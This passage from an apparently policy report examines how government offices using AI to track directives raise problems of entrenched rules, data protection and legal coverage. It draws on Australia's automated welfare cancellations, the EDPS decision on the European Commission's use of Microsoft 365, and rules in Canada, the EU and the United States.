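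An office working on paper could also have kept applying the old "must", because the procedures were as outdated as the code. But an official would have had to order the cancellation and might have asked whether it was necessary, whereas the software cancelled payments without that step. A better design would have kept the automatic records and reminders but asked the official separately whether there was an excuse and whether to stop the payment. The second question would make little difference if officials always answered yes, as the Polish experience suggests they might.

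Australia relies more on automation than New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, according to a Deloitte comparison reported in InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*. None of those four countries relied heavily on automation, and those that used it did so mostly for analysis rather than enforcement. The comparison does not show that their decisions were more accurate.

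### What carries over to an AI classifier

A classification layer for directives could become entrenched by a similar route, although language models would change some of the steps.

| Step | In the TCF | With an AI classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone translates a rule | Programmers coded "must cancel" | An official writes a definition of "complete" into the prompt |
| The translation escapes legal review | Policy staff and lawyers relied on each other | Lawyers can read a prompt more easily than code, but may never see it |
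| Staff treat the output as the rule | Officials stopped at the question of an excuse | Officials accept the labels, and an assistant may reuse them as precedents |
| Affected people cannot see the rule | Letters gave no detailed reasons | A ministry sees that it is late, but not the definition behind the label |
| Correction is slow | Repairs to one error caused another | Editing a prompt takes minutes, but retesting it takes longer |

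Suppose the prime minister amends the export refund order after a fraud case, so that the finance ministry may hold back suspicious claims. If the prompt still defines "complete" as every claim paid, the model may keep marking the ministry late for using a power it now has. The office needs a record that links each instruction in the prompt to the order or law behind it, so that when either changes, it can check the other. A language model could help by comparing an amended order with the prompt and listing possible conflicts, which conventional compliance software cannot do.

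Finding the people or ministries harmed by a language model's mistakes would be harder. The TCF made the same mistake in all 985 cancellations, so one database search could list them. If a language model mislabelled 5% of 985 directives, about 49 would be wrong, and no search would reliably find them. Someone would have to reread the files, or estimate the number of errors from a sample without knowing which labels outside it to correct.

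In Australia the software stayed the same after the law changed. If an office uses a language model, a supplier's update may also change the labels even when the law has not changed, so an office that retests its system only when the law changes would miss some faults.

Language models also make it more tempting to automate the discretion itself. Software with fixed rules can take a circumstance into account only if a programmer has provided for it. A language model could find a note in the file that someone who missed a morning appointment came in that afternoon, and recommend continuing their payment. This could help an official who would otherwise overlook the note. But Australian courts have not yet settled whether every discretion must be exercised by a person, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate any discretion without independent external legal advice.

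## European Commission: data protection inside a government's own office software

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024) found that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had broken data protection rules for EU institutions that the Commission itself had proposed. The decision concerned Microsoft 365, which Commission staff use for email, documents and video meetings. The data were in accounts that needed a login, the contract let the Commission audit Microsoft, and the case did not involve hackers.

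Data protection law covers both keeping outsiders away from personal data and what an organisation does with the data it is allowed to hold: why it collects them, how much it needs, who else receives them and when it deletes them. A directive tracker raises all these questions because it can hold unpublished drafts, citizens' cases and a record of which officials were late. Pakistan's ministries had about a week to upload their data, which left little time to answer these questions.

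### What Microsoft collected

The Commission signed its contract with Microsoft Ireland on 7 May 2021. Under data protection law, the Commission is the controller, which decides what personal data to process and why. Microsoft is its processor, which may act only on the Commission's documented instructions. The EDPS opened its investigation five days after the signing because it had signs that problems from an earlier investigation remained. It had noted in that investigation that over 45,000 staff of EU institutions used Microsoft products, and that they also handled data about people outside the institutions.

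The contract sorted the data by how Microsoft obtained them.

| Data | Where they came from | What the contract left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer data | Emails, files and other material from staff | Where Microsoft would store some of it |
| Service-generated data | Logs of how staff used the online services | Which personal data the logs contained, and where they went |
| Diagnostic data | Reports from software installed on staff computers | Which personal data the reports contained, and where they went |
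| Professional services data | Product support and consulting | Where Microsoft would store them |

The Commission could not tell from these categories which facts about its staff Microsoft was recording. Under the contract, the logs and diagnostic reports could contain almost anything that counts as personal data. The Commission gave the EDPS a list of hundreds of events that created a log entry, such as previewing a file, moving an email or ending a call, but the list did not show what Microsoft recorded about each one. The EDPS concluded that the logs might allow someone to track users "in extreme detail".

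The Commission and Microsoft gave different reasons for the missing list. The Commission reported that Microsoft considered the information a trade secret and a security risk. Microsoft Ireland told the EDPS that it could not draw up a complete list because its systems generated the data automatically. The EDPS took this to suggest that neither party fully knew what the logs contained. It also asked why a confidentiality agreement would not have protected any trade secrets, and the Commission had no answer.

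A directive tracker would produce similar logs. Even if the export refund order names nobody, the log of who opened it, when and for how long contains personal data about civil servants.

### Purposes that the two sides read differently

The contract let Microsoft use personal data to "provide" its services and for its own "business operations". Providing a service included improving "user productivity", "quality" and "efficacy". The EDPS found these terms too vague. That seems right, since almost any study of how people work could count as an attempt to make them more productive.

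The Commission and Microsoft disagreed even about what "troubleshooting" covered. The Commission thought Microsoft could use the Commission's data only to fix services the Commission subscribed to. In a letter that the Commission passed to the EDPS, Microsoft described troubleshooting as a more general term that also applied to other online services. In December 2023 they amended the contract to limit "ongoing improvement" to the Commission's own services, but did not change the wording on troubleshooting.

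Microsoft's business operations included billing, paying its partners and forecasting sales. The EDPS held that some of these operations, such as developing new tools and pricing models, were unnecessary for services the Commission had already bought. It cited a 2019 Dutch justice ministry report that quotes Microsoft as promising to "use data to the max, within what the law allows us".

Microsoft said that for business operations it used only statistics calculated from logs in which codes replaced names. The EDPS still classed the logs as personal data. Microsoft kept a table linking the codes to users, and it sometimes had to identify someone, for example to investigate a security incident. Replacing a secretary's name with a staff number in a directive tracker would have the same limitation.

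Microsoft argued that no customer could reasonably tell a cloud company in detail how to run its core business, and that a fixed contract could not describe constantly changing security measures. The EDPS agreed that a supplier may choose its own hardware and detailed security measures, but held that the controller must decide which types of personal data the supplier processes and for what purposes. The troubleshooting dispute supports the EDPS's position, because the Commission could not control a use of its data that it did not know it had permitted.

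This standard is demanding, though. Irish lawyers quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU body's data-deal decision highlighted* say many organisations do not routinely go into so much detail. A prime minister's office buying a small AI system would probably have less bargaining power than the Commission, which negotiated for the EU institutions as a group.

The Commission also pointed to its privacy statement and its public record of how it used the data. The EDPS replied that such documents inform people but do not bind the supplier. The same is true of Britain's transparency records, since a supplier has to follow only its contract and the law.

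### Data that left Europe

Microsoft promised to store some of the Commission's material in the EU, including mailboxes, SharePoint sites and files on OneDrive, its online storage service. The promise did not cover logs, diagnostic reports or support data, which Microsoft could send to the United States or any other country where it or its subcontractors operated.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts remote access from abroad as a transfer, so a file held in a European data centre may be transferred when a helpdesk worker in another country opens it. The Commission argued that its stored data were not transferred while they were "at rest". The EDPS called this superfluous, because data that are moving are by definition not at rest.

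EU rules for sending personal data abroad depend on the destination country. An "adequacy decision" is the Commission's judgement that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. For countries without one, the institution sending the data normally has to assess the risks and add safeguards. The EDPS found that the Commission had not worked out which data would go to whom, in which countries and why, so it could not know which safeguards it needed.

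The contract also left the Commission exposed to secret requests for data, because a foreign government's law could forbid Microsoft to tell the Commission about that government's demands. The Commission had not checked whether the countries concerned placed proper limits on such bans. For a tracker containing unpublished orders, secret requests would put confidentiality at risk as well as privacy.

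### From the order to the closed case

The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to comply. The Commission had to stop data flows to countries without an adequacy decision, map the remaining transfers, and specify the data and purposes in binding terms. The United States had an adequacy decision by then, so the suspension did not apply to it. The EDPS did not order the Commission to stop using Microsoft 365.

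As Supervisor, Wiewiórowski closed the case on 11 July 2025 with *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (2025). By then the Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes for processing them, named the permitted recipients and countries, and given Microsoft binding instructions. Microsoft had finished its "EU Data Boundary", a commitment to keep more processing in Europe, which still has exceptions. The Commission and Microsoft had also changed their contract so that only EU or member-state law could stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a request for data processed in Europe.

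The Commission had not fully complied with the literal terms of the order to suspend transfers. Its own documents showed that some data had gone after the deadline to countries without an adequacy decision. Wiewiórowski accepted these transfers because they were rare and EU law allows exceptions for important reasons of public interest. He also gave the Commission credit for measures it had scheduled but not yet implemented. A model comparing the order with the Commission's report might well have labelled implementation incomplete, but Wiewiórowski, a named official with the authority to decide, explained why he considered the infringements remedied.

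The EDPS made clear that the closure concerned only certain provisions and did not mean that the Commission complied with the rest, according to Crowell & Moring's *Cloud GDPR risks highlighted by European Commission ruling over Microsoft 365 use*. The letter also does not mention AI assistants.

The Commission went to court on 17 May 2024 to have the decision annulled, and Microsoft Ireland did the same four days later, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*. Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance* reported that both cases were still pending in December 2024. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled or the Commission and Microsoft Ireland have withdrawn their cases.

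A separate case could reopen the question of data transfers to the United States. A French lawmaker wants the EU's highest court to strike down the adequacy decision, and Microsoft has won permission to help the Commission defend it (Grande, 2026, *Microsoft Joins Fight To Preserve EU-US Data Transfer Pact*). If the lawmaker wins, the Commission would probably need another legal basis for sending data there.

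### The same questions for a directive tracker

The EU's rules for its own institutions are a useful test for any tracker, although they do not bind other governments. Purpose limitation means collecting personal data for specific, stated purposes and not using them in ways that conflict with those purposes. Data minimisation means processing no more personal data than those purposes require.

In the invented refund case, the prime minister's office wants to know whether ministries have resolved the delays. It needs the number and value of the claims paid, but not the exporters' bank details or tax files. The finance ministry can keep those and give an auditor access to a random sample. If the ministry instead uploads all 1,000 claim files as evidence, the tracker will hold a second copy of the tax records that more people can read.

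The order's text may be worth keeping for decades, but an exporter's contact details may serve no purpose once the ministry has paid the claim and the time for objections has passed. A single retention period for the whole tracker would therefore be too long for some data or too short for others. The Commission's contract let Microsoft keep most types of personal data, other than the stored customer data, until it stopped providing the service.

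The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to see data about them and have errors corrected. An exporter could use such a right to challenge a record that wrongly shows a claim as paid. But to correct the error, the office has to be able to find every copy of it, including those in the model's logs and summaries.

Supplier access needs equally specific terms. A contract could let the supplier's support staff open a directive only after a named official approves the request, and require a record of what they opened. Otherwise, a technician investigating a fault might read an unpublished order that most ministers have not seen.

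**Training is a separate purpose.** If a contract lets a supplier use directives to "improve quality", the supplier might think this covers training its next model, while the office thinks it covers fixing bugs. The contract should say whether training is allowed, because deleting a directive from the tracker would not undo training already done on it. The office faces the same question if it trains a classifier on its own files, since exporters gave their details to obtain refunds.

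Reuse for staff appraisal is harder to judge. EU institutions that want to use data for a new purpose, without consent or a law that permits it, have to consider five factors. Applied to a tracker's records of late tasks, they point in different directions:

- The link between the purposes is fairly close, since both concern whether officials do their work.
- The context counts against reuse if officials recorded the delays candidly in order to agree on a realistic date.
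- The nature of the data may be harmless, but an explanation for a delay could mention someone's illness.
- The consequences could be serious, because an official might miss a promotion over a deadline that the model invented.
- Safeguards would help if officials could see the record and correct it before the appraisal.

An office could defend judging officials on verified delays that they knew would count, but using every label the model had ever produced would be much harder to justify. It would also damage the tracker, because officials who expect their explanations to affect their careers will write safer ones.

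### An assistant that searches across ministries

An AI assistant can expose files without bypassing access controls. Suppose someone at the digital affairs ministry once gave all civil servants access to a folder about the refund portal. The folder contains technical reports and a disciplinary complaint against the portal's manager. For years almost nobody opens it, because only the portal team knows where it is.

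The government then introduces an assistant that searches every file a user is allowed to open. When a junior official in the commerce ministry asks why refunds are late, the assistant summarises the complaint. It has followed the permissions correctly, but they were too broad, and the mistake had gone unnoticed because the folder was obscure. If the official pastes the summary into the tracker, people without access to the folder can read it too.

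The risk is greater if the assistant searches using its own account, which has access to every ministry's files, and is not programmed to check what each user may see. Folder restrictions would then offer no protection, even if they were set correctly.

Ministries can reduce the problem by reviewing folders with wide access before they connect an assistant, and by leaving personnel and disciplinary files out of the search. They can also test the assistant by planting harmless marked documents in restricted folders, logging in as a junior official and asking questions that the documents would answer. If the assistant reveals a marked document, the ministry has found a fault without exposing a real person's file. The tests need repeating because staff change jobs and create new folders.

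Permissions do not make the answers reliable, since text inside a submitted document can distort a model's output.

### Deleting personal data and keeping the logs

Data protection gives an office reason to delete some of the logs that an auditor needs to reconstruct how the AI assigned a label, because keeping every log indefinitely would build up a detailed history of citizens and staff. If the office deleted all the logs early, nobody could trace mistakes.

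The Australian case shows the danger of deleting records too soon, because the unlawful cancellations went on for 17 months before lawyers noticed. If the department had deleted its records after one year, it would already have lost the records of about 200 of the 985 cancellations, and the people affected would have found it much harder to prove that they were owed compensation.

One way to reconcile the two aims is to remove names before the model reads the text. The software replaces an exporter's name with a code, and the log keeps the coded text exactly as the model received it. A separate body, such as the auditor general, holds the table that links codes to names and deletes it once the time for objections has passed. Under the EDPS's reasoning about Microsoft's logs, the log contains personal data as long as anyone can use the table to identify people. Even after the table is deleted,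 details such as "the only carpet exporter in the district" could identify someone, so the office would have to check for those too.

This method does not suit every field in the log. The system is accountable partly because it records which official accepted a label, so the office should keep that official's name for as long as someone could still challenge the label. The office can restrict who sees the name and prohibit using the log for routine staff appraisals.

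The office can also keep different amounts of detail for different labels. If it applies 10,000 labels a year, it could keep the full text for a random sample of about 450, enough for a fair estimate of the error rate. For the rest, it could delete the text earlier and keep the label, the date and the versions of the model and prompt. But the sample doesn't help an exporter whose file is outside it. Labels that could harm someone, such as one that closes a complaint, therefore need full records until the time for objections has passed. If anyone reports a possible fault, the office should immediately stop deleting the affected records.

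When the office deletes a text, it can keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole document. If a ministry later produces its own copy, an auditor can calculate that copy's fingerprint and check whether it matches the text the model processed. This works only if someone has kept a copy, because the document cannot be restored from its fingerprint.

### Local and cloud models

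A government can avoid sending directives to a supplier by running a model on its own servers. The EDPS noted that an EU institution can do its work without Microsoft's cloud services, as the EDPS and many other EU bodies did. Local hosting would remove only some of the problems in the Commission case.

| Question | Commercial cloud model | Model on the government's own servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
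| Who receives the directives? | The supplier, and possibly its subcontractors | Only the government, unless the software reports back or the supplier provides remote support |
| Could a foreign authority demand them from the supplier? | Yes, if its law applies to the supplier | Only if the supplier has obtained a copy |
| Who decides when the model changes? | Often the supplier | The government |
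| Who installs security updates? | Mostly the supplier | The government |
| Who decides the purposes, permissions and retention periods? | The government | The government |

Storing cloud data in a European data centre does not fully protect it from foreign governments' demands. Microsoft executives admitted under oath in June 2025 that they could not guarantee that European data would be kept from the US government, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data*, a trade-press article highly critical of the company. This does not show that the US government has obtained any such data, but a prime minister's office might reasonably want that guarantee for its most sensitive orders.

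Software installed locally can still send data elsewhere. In the Commission case, programs on the Commission's own computers sent diagnostic data to Microsoft. An office that runs its own model should therefore block outgoing connections it does not need and check the remaining traffic.

Microsoft also argued that cloud customers get security updates immediately, while customers who run their own software may stay vulnerable while they wait. The EDPS answered that the Commission could install updates as soon as they came out if it was vigilant enough. This is a fair answer for an institution with a large IT department, but less so for a small office with two technicians. The office would also have to test whether the model it can run itself classifies directives as well as the cloud model.

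Local hosting would not fix the overshared folder or prevent the misuse of lateness records. The junior official's answer would still include the disciplinary complaint, and the ministry could still upload 1,000 tax files when a total would be enough. A secretary may also worry less about a foreign supplier than about the prime minister's office, which has full access to the records wherever the model runs.

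## Canada, the European Union and the United States: whether the rules reach a system that only advises

In Canada, the European Union and the United States, a directive tracker is not exempt from the main rules on government AI just because its AI only advises and officials make the final decisions. But these rules mostly protect people and firms from decisions about them, and most labels on directives concern ministries.

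### One tracker, four uses

Suppose Canada, an EU country and the United States each run the same tracker, built on a language model, and officials formally approve every label. The tracker files the invented export refund order under "tax" and suggests finance as the lead ministry. It sets a 30-day deadline and sends the finance secretary an alert on day 31. It also marks each directive as complete or incomplete and scores each ministry every month, and the prime minister or president sees the scores in a ranking. A year later, the office that manages senior appointments asks for a list of late tasks under each secretary's name and uses it in annual appraisals.

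The appraisals need no new software, because the tracker already records who was late. Legally, though, they change almost everything.

### Canada: advice counts if it concerns a client

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) is a standing policy that binds federal departments, not the kind of order a tracker follows. It applies to any system that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a "client". An administrative decision is one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

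The policy covers many systems that only advise. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partly automated if an officer sees a score, summary or recommendation from the system while deciding. A system without AI also counts if it uses fixed rules to replace or assist human judgement.

The policy covers only "clients", meaning individuals (including federal employees) and businesses. A ministry is neither, so the tracker's sorting, alerts and ministry scores probably fall outside the policy. The guide also excludes programme evaluation and other work that does not affect anyone's rights or interests.

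The appraisals fall within the directive's scope. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists performance management among the internal services that an earlier revision added. The finance ministry's score might be subject to none of the policy's duties, but those duties would apply if the same late tasks were listed under the secretary's name.

Before launching a covered system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's design, its data and the decisions it affects. The answers determine an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact), and higher levels require stricter safeguards. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, adopting those safeguards does not lower the level.

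Systems at levels 2, 3 and 4 need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system launches. It must also give affected people a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached a decision. Under the 2023 version of the policy, a system could decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a person had to make the final decision at levels 3 and 4.

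That version also gave auditors access that Pakistan has not promised for PMOS. If a department uses a supplier's proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it for an audit or a court case, and to let outside experts do so. The supplier must also give the department every released version of the software. A company that sells access to a language model over the internet is unlikely to hand over the model itself, so a department that took this clause literally might have to run its own model.

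The policy changed again on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the amendments as increasing transparency, making senior officials more accountable and strengthening testing and monitoring. The questionnaire now covers systems and their effects in more detail. The scope guide of the same date still excludes decisions that do not directly affect clients, but it invites departments to follow the policy voluntarily for systems that support policy decisions.

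Because Canada's policy emphasises judgement, it would also cover some software without AI, including software like Australia's. The guide excludes programs that apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. Australia's automatic cancellations arguably applied such a rule while the law required officials to cancel the payment. Once Parliament gave officials a choice, the same code was replacing their judgement. But the Canadian policy covers systems from before April 2020 only after a significant modification. Australia's system dated from 2018, and its fault was that nobody had modified this part of it, so a Canadian equivalent might not have been covered.

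### The EU's AI Act: sorting orders and rating people

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A government system usually counts as high-risk only if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including policing, migration and employment. Tracking a government's own orders is not on the list. A tracker that only sorts orders and reminds ministries is therefore probably not high-risk and does not need an exemption.

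If the tracker is used in a listed area, most likely the management of workers, it may still be exempt. Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs only a "narrow procedural task", and recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of classifying incoming documents into categories. The reasoning is that such sorting does not materially influence the decision that follows.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets this exemption narrowly. The exemption covers software that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for, as stated on the form. It does not cover software that scores or ranks documents, or that makes a value judgement about them, such as labelling them "useful" or "less useful".

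On that reading, filing the refund order under "tax" is a narrow procedural task, but marking it urgent or complete is not. A government also could not claim the exemption for the sorting component alone if the component's labels fed into the appraisals. The European Commission would assess the connected components as one system if together they materially influenced a decision about an individual.

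Whether an alert is exempt can depend on where the deadline comes from. The draft guidelines exempt a program that only warns a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end, because the date comes from the contract. A reminder about a deadline set in the prime minister's order is similar. The tracker's 30-day deadline is different because the model generated it, and the secretary would not be late without it.

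Point 4 of Annex III covers systems used to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work or to decide on promotion and dismissal. The secretaries' appraisals fit this description. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reads the draft guidelines the same way, though it notes that routine, low-impact tools can fall outside the high-risk rules.

A government could not claim the exemption by calling the appraisal list a set of sorted documents, because the exemption excludes any system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data to evaluate things such as people's reliability or performance at work. Requiring an official to approve the result would not be enough to avoid the high-risk category either, because the draft guidelines interpret "decisions" about employment to include those that a person formally makes while relying significantly on the system.

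The ministry scores are harder to classify because a ministry is not a natural person. Under the draft guidelines, a lending system that assesses only companies is not high-risk, even when the owner's creditworthiness is checked to back a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. A government could similarly argue that the tracker assesses the finance ministry and not its secretary. That argument is plausible if the scores guide budgets or show where ministries need help, but less convincing if the secretary personally receives the alerts and has to explain the score to the prime minister.

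Much depends on the purpose stated by the system's provider, the body that develops it or has it developed. If that purpose is "monitoring ministries only", the tracker could stay out of the high-risk category until the appointments office starts using the list of late tasks. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the appointments office could acquire them just by requesting the list as a spreadsheet and using it.

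### Duties that start in December 2027

The 2024 text of the Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically while it runs. The provider must design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Polish case suggests, however, that formal powers and awareness may not be enough.

The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use one. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

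A secretary who missed a promotion could use that right to ask where the 30-day deadline came from. But the six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, since the fault in Australia went unnoticed for much longer.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amendment appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

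An EU government that started using the tracker for appraisals in autumn 2026 could therefore do so for more than a year before the high-risk duties applied. Under the 2024 text, public authorities had until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance.

### SCHUFA: a score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, when the person explicitly consents, a contract requires such a decision or a law authorises it. A prime minister's office would probably argue that its decisions are never solely automated, because officials approve the labels and a panel conducts the appraisals.

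The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

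In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

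The appraisals could produce the same gap. Suppose the panel denies promotion to almost every secretary with a low punctuality score. The panel cannot explain the scores, because it did not produce them, and the prime minister's office says it only supplied information. Under the court's reasoning, producing the score could count as the decision, and the office would then have to justify the score.

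The court's reasoning might not apply if an official at the prime minister's office had properly checked each late task before the score reached the panel. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that token human involvement does not count. Clicking "accept" on 60 labels in a morning looks like token involvement. A low override rate would not prove that the checks were inadequate, but it would be a reason to ask what the officials had read.

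By the logic of SCHUFA, the model has in effect made the decision if the prime minister always accepts its choice of lead ministry. But the GDPR protects only living people, so the finance ministry cannot invoke Article 22 against a bad label.

Exporters would also struggle to use it. A sole trader is a natural person, but marking the refund order complete does not cancel that trader's claim. The finance ministry still owes the money, although nobody is pressing it to pay. A model that rated each claim for possible fraud would be much closer to SCHUFA if officials nearly always withheld payment after a bad rating.

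### The United States: "a principal basis"

American agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect must be on something the definition lists, such as civil rights, access to employment, safety or access to critical government services. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, this category replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety.

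AI can be high-impact even when humans oversee it. But if it contributes to a decision without being a principal basis for the outcome, the special safeguards do not apply. For the contract tool at Veterans Affairs, this depends on how reviewers used the "munchable" label. If they reread each contract and reached their own view, the label may have only prompted the review. If they mainly checked whether anyone had objected, the label was probably a principal basis for cancelling the contract.

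The tracker's sorting and alerts would rarely meet this definition. Ministry scores probably would not either, though the definition refers to the rights and access of an "individual or entity", and a department that lost critical resources because of its score might try to argue that it was an entity. A company waiting for a refund would have a better argument if the model's output had determined whether it got paid.

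The appraisals are again the clearest case. Vought presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for managing federal employees' performance or deciding their pay, promotion or dismissal. An agency official can rebut the presumption in writing, but the agency must publish a summary of the reasons where the law allows.

High-impact uses require testing before deployment and an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a person. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices. Each agency's chief AI officer may waive some of the practices if following them would increase risks or unacceptably impede critical operations.

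The memorandum gives the public no rights, so these protections are weaker than they look from outside government. A secretary in Europe could rely on the GDPR in court, while an American official would need another law.

The memorandum requires most agencies to list their uses of AI, including low-impact ones, at least once a year and publish a version of the list. An American directive tracker should therefore appear there even if none of the special safeguards apply. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. It also does not count software as AI if people wrote all its rules, which would exclude systems like Poland's questionnaire and Australia's compliance software.

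In December 2025 OMB added a memorandum on buying language models, with contract requirements on accuracy and ideological neutrality. It might make a supplier disclose more about a model, but it did not change the definition of high-impact AI, so it would not make a ministry's score a high-impact use.

### The label that nobody has to justify

| Use of the tracker | Canada | EU AI Act | United States |
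| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting orders by subject | Probably outside | Probably not high-risk | Not high-impact, but on the public list |
| Alerts to senior officials | Probably outside | Probably not high-risk, unless part of monitoring staff | Probably not high-impact, but on the public list |
| Scores for ministries | Probably outside | Unclear if they amount to scores for the people in charge | Probably not high-impact, but on the public list |
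| Appraisals of named officials | Covered | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Presumed high-impact if the output is a principal basis |

All three sets of rules are strongest when the tracker harms an official. In the refund example, however, a mistaken "complete" label improves the finance secretary's record and harms the exporters still waiting for their money, though it is not formally a decision about them. In Canada and the EU, the label would probably not create a duty to test the model, and in the United States the tracker would probably appear on a list.

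The first reason to close this gap is that a model can make the same mistake whoever the label concerns. Vought acknowledges that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision, or when nobody notices that a decision took place. Closing a file fits both descriptions. Nobody is likely to report the mistake, so a rule would have to require checks.

The checks could also take little work. Canada's peer review applies to a system once before launch, not to each of its labels. Two people could check a random sample of 457 labels in about 76 hours, as in the earlier calculation. Starting early would help, because it may be too late to find out how the model chose the deadlines by the time the appointments office asks which tasks are late.

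Defenders of lighter rules could reply that governments have always made internal judgements without an impact assessment. A prime minister may decide informally that the finance ministry is slow, and parliament can judge the government by its results. If every summary that influenced a minister needed a peer review, officials would spend time assessing even minor tools, such as software that sorts email. Publishing details of a tracker could also reveal unannounced policies, although a regulator could inspect the tracker in private.

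Complex rules create problems of their own. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and suppliers can struggle to navigate American guidance on AI, particularly when deciding at what stage of a purchase to assess the risks. The EU postponed the duties in its own AI rules partly because the supporting standards were late. An office facing too much paperwork might go back to relying on clerks' unrecorded guesses, or its staff might paste orders into a chatbot without telling anyone.

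These objections are persuasive for sorting directives and for sending reminders of dates stated in the order, but weaker for labels that close a file. A prime minister who thinks a ministry is slow can at least be asked why, and will not form the same opinion about hundreds of directives a month. Canada's invitation to comply voluntarily would suit a careful office, but the office that decides whether to comply is also the one whose figures look better when the model's labels are lenient.

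A narrower rule could depend on a label's effect rather than on whom it names. Any office using AI to track directives would list the system publicly and keep basic logs. If the system's labels could end follow-up on something people outside government are waiting for, the auditor general would also check a sample of closed files against independent evidence. For the refund order, that would mean asking the finance ministry for the full list of overdue claims and checking which it had not paid.
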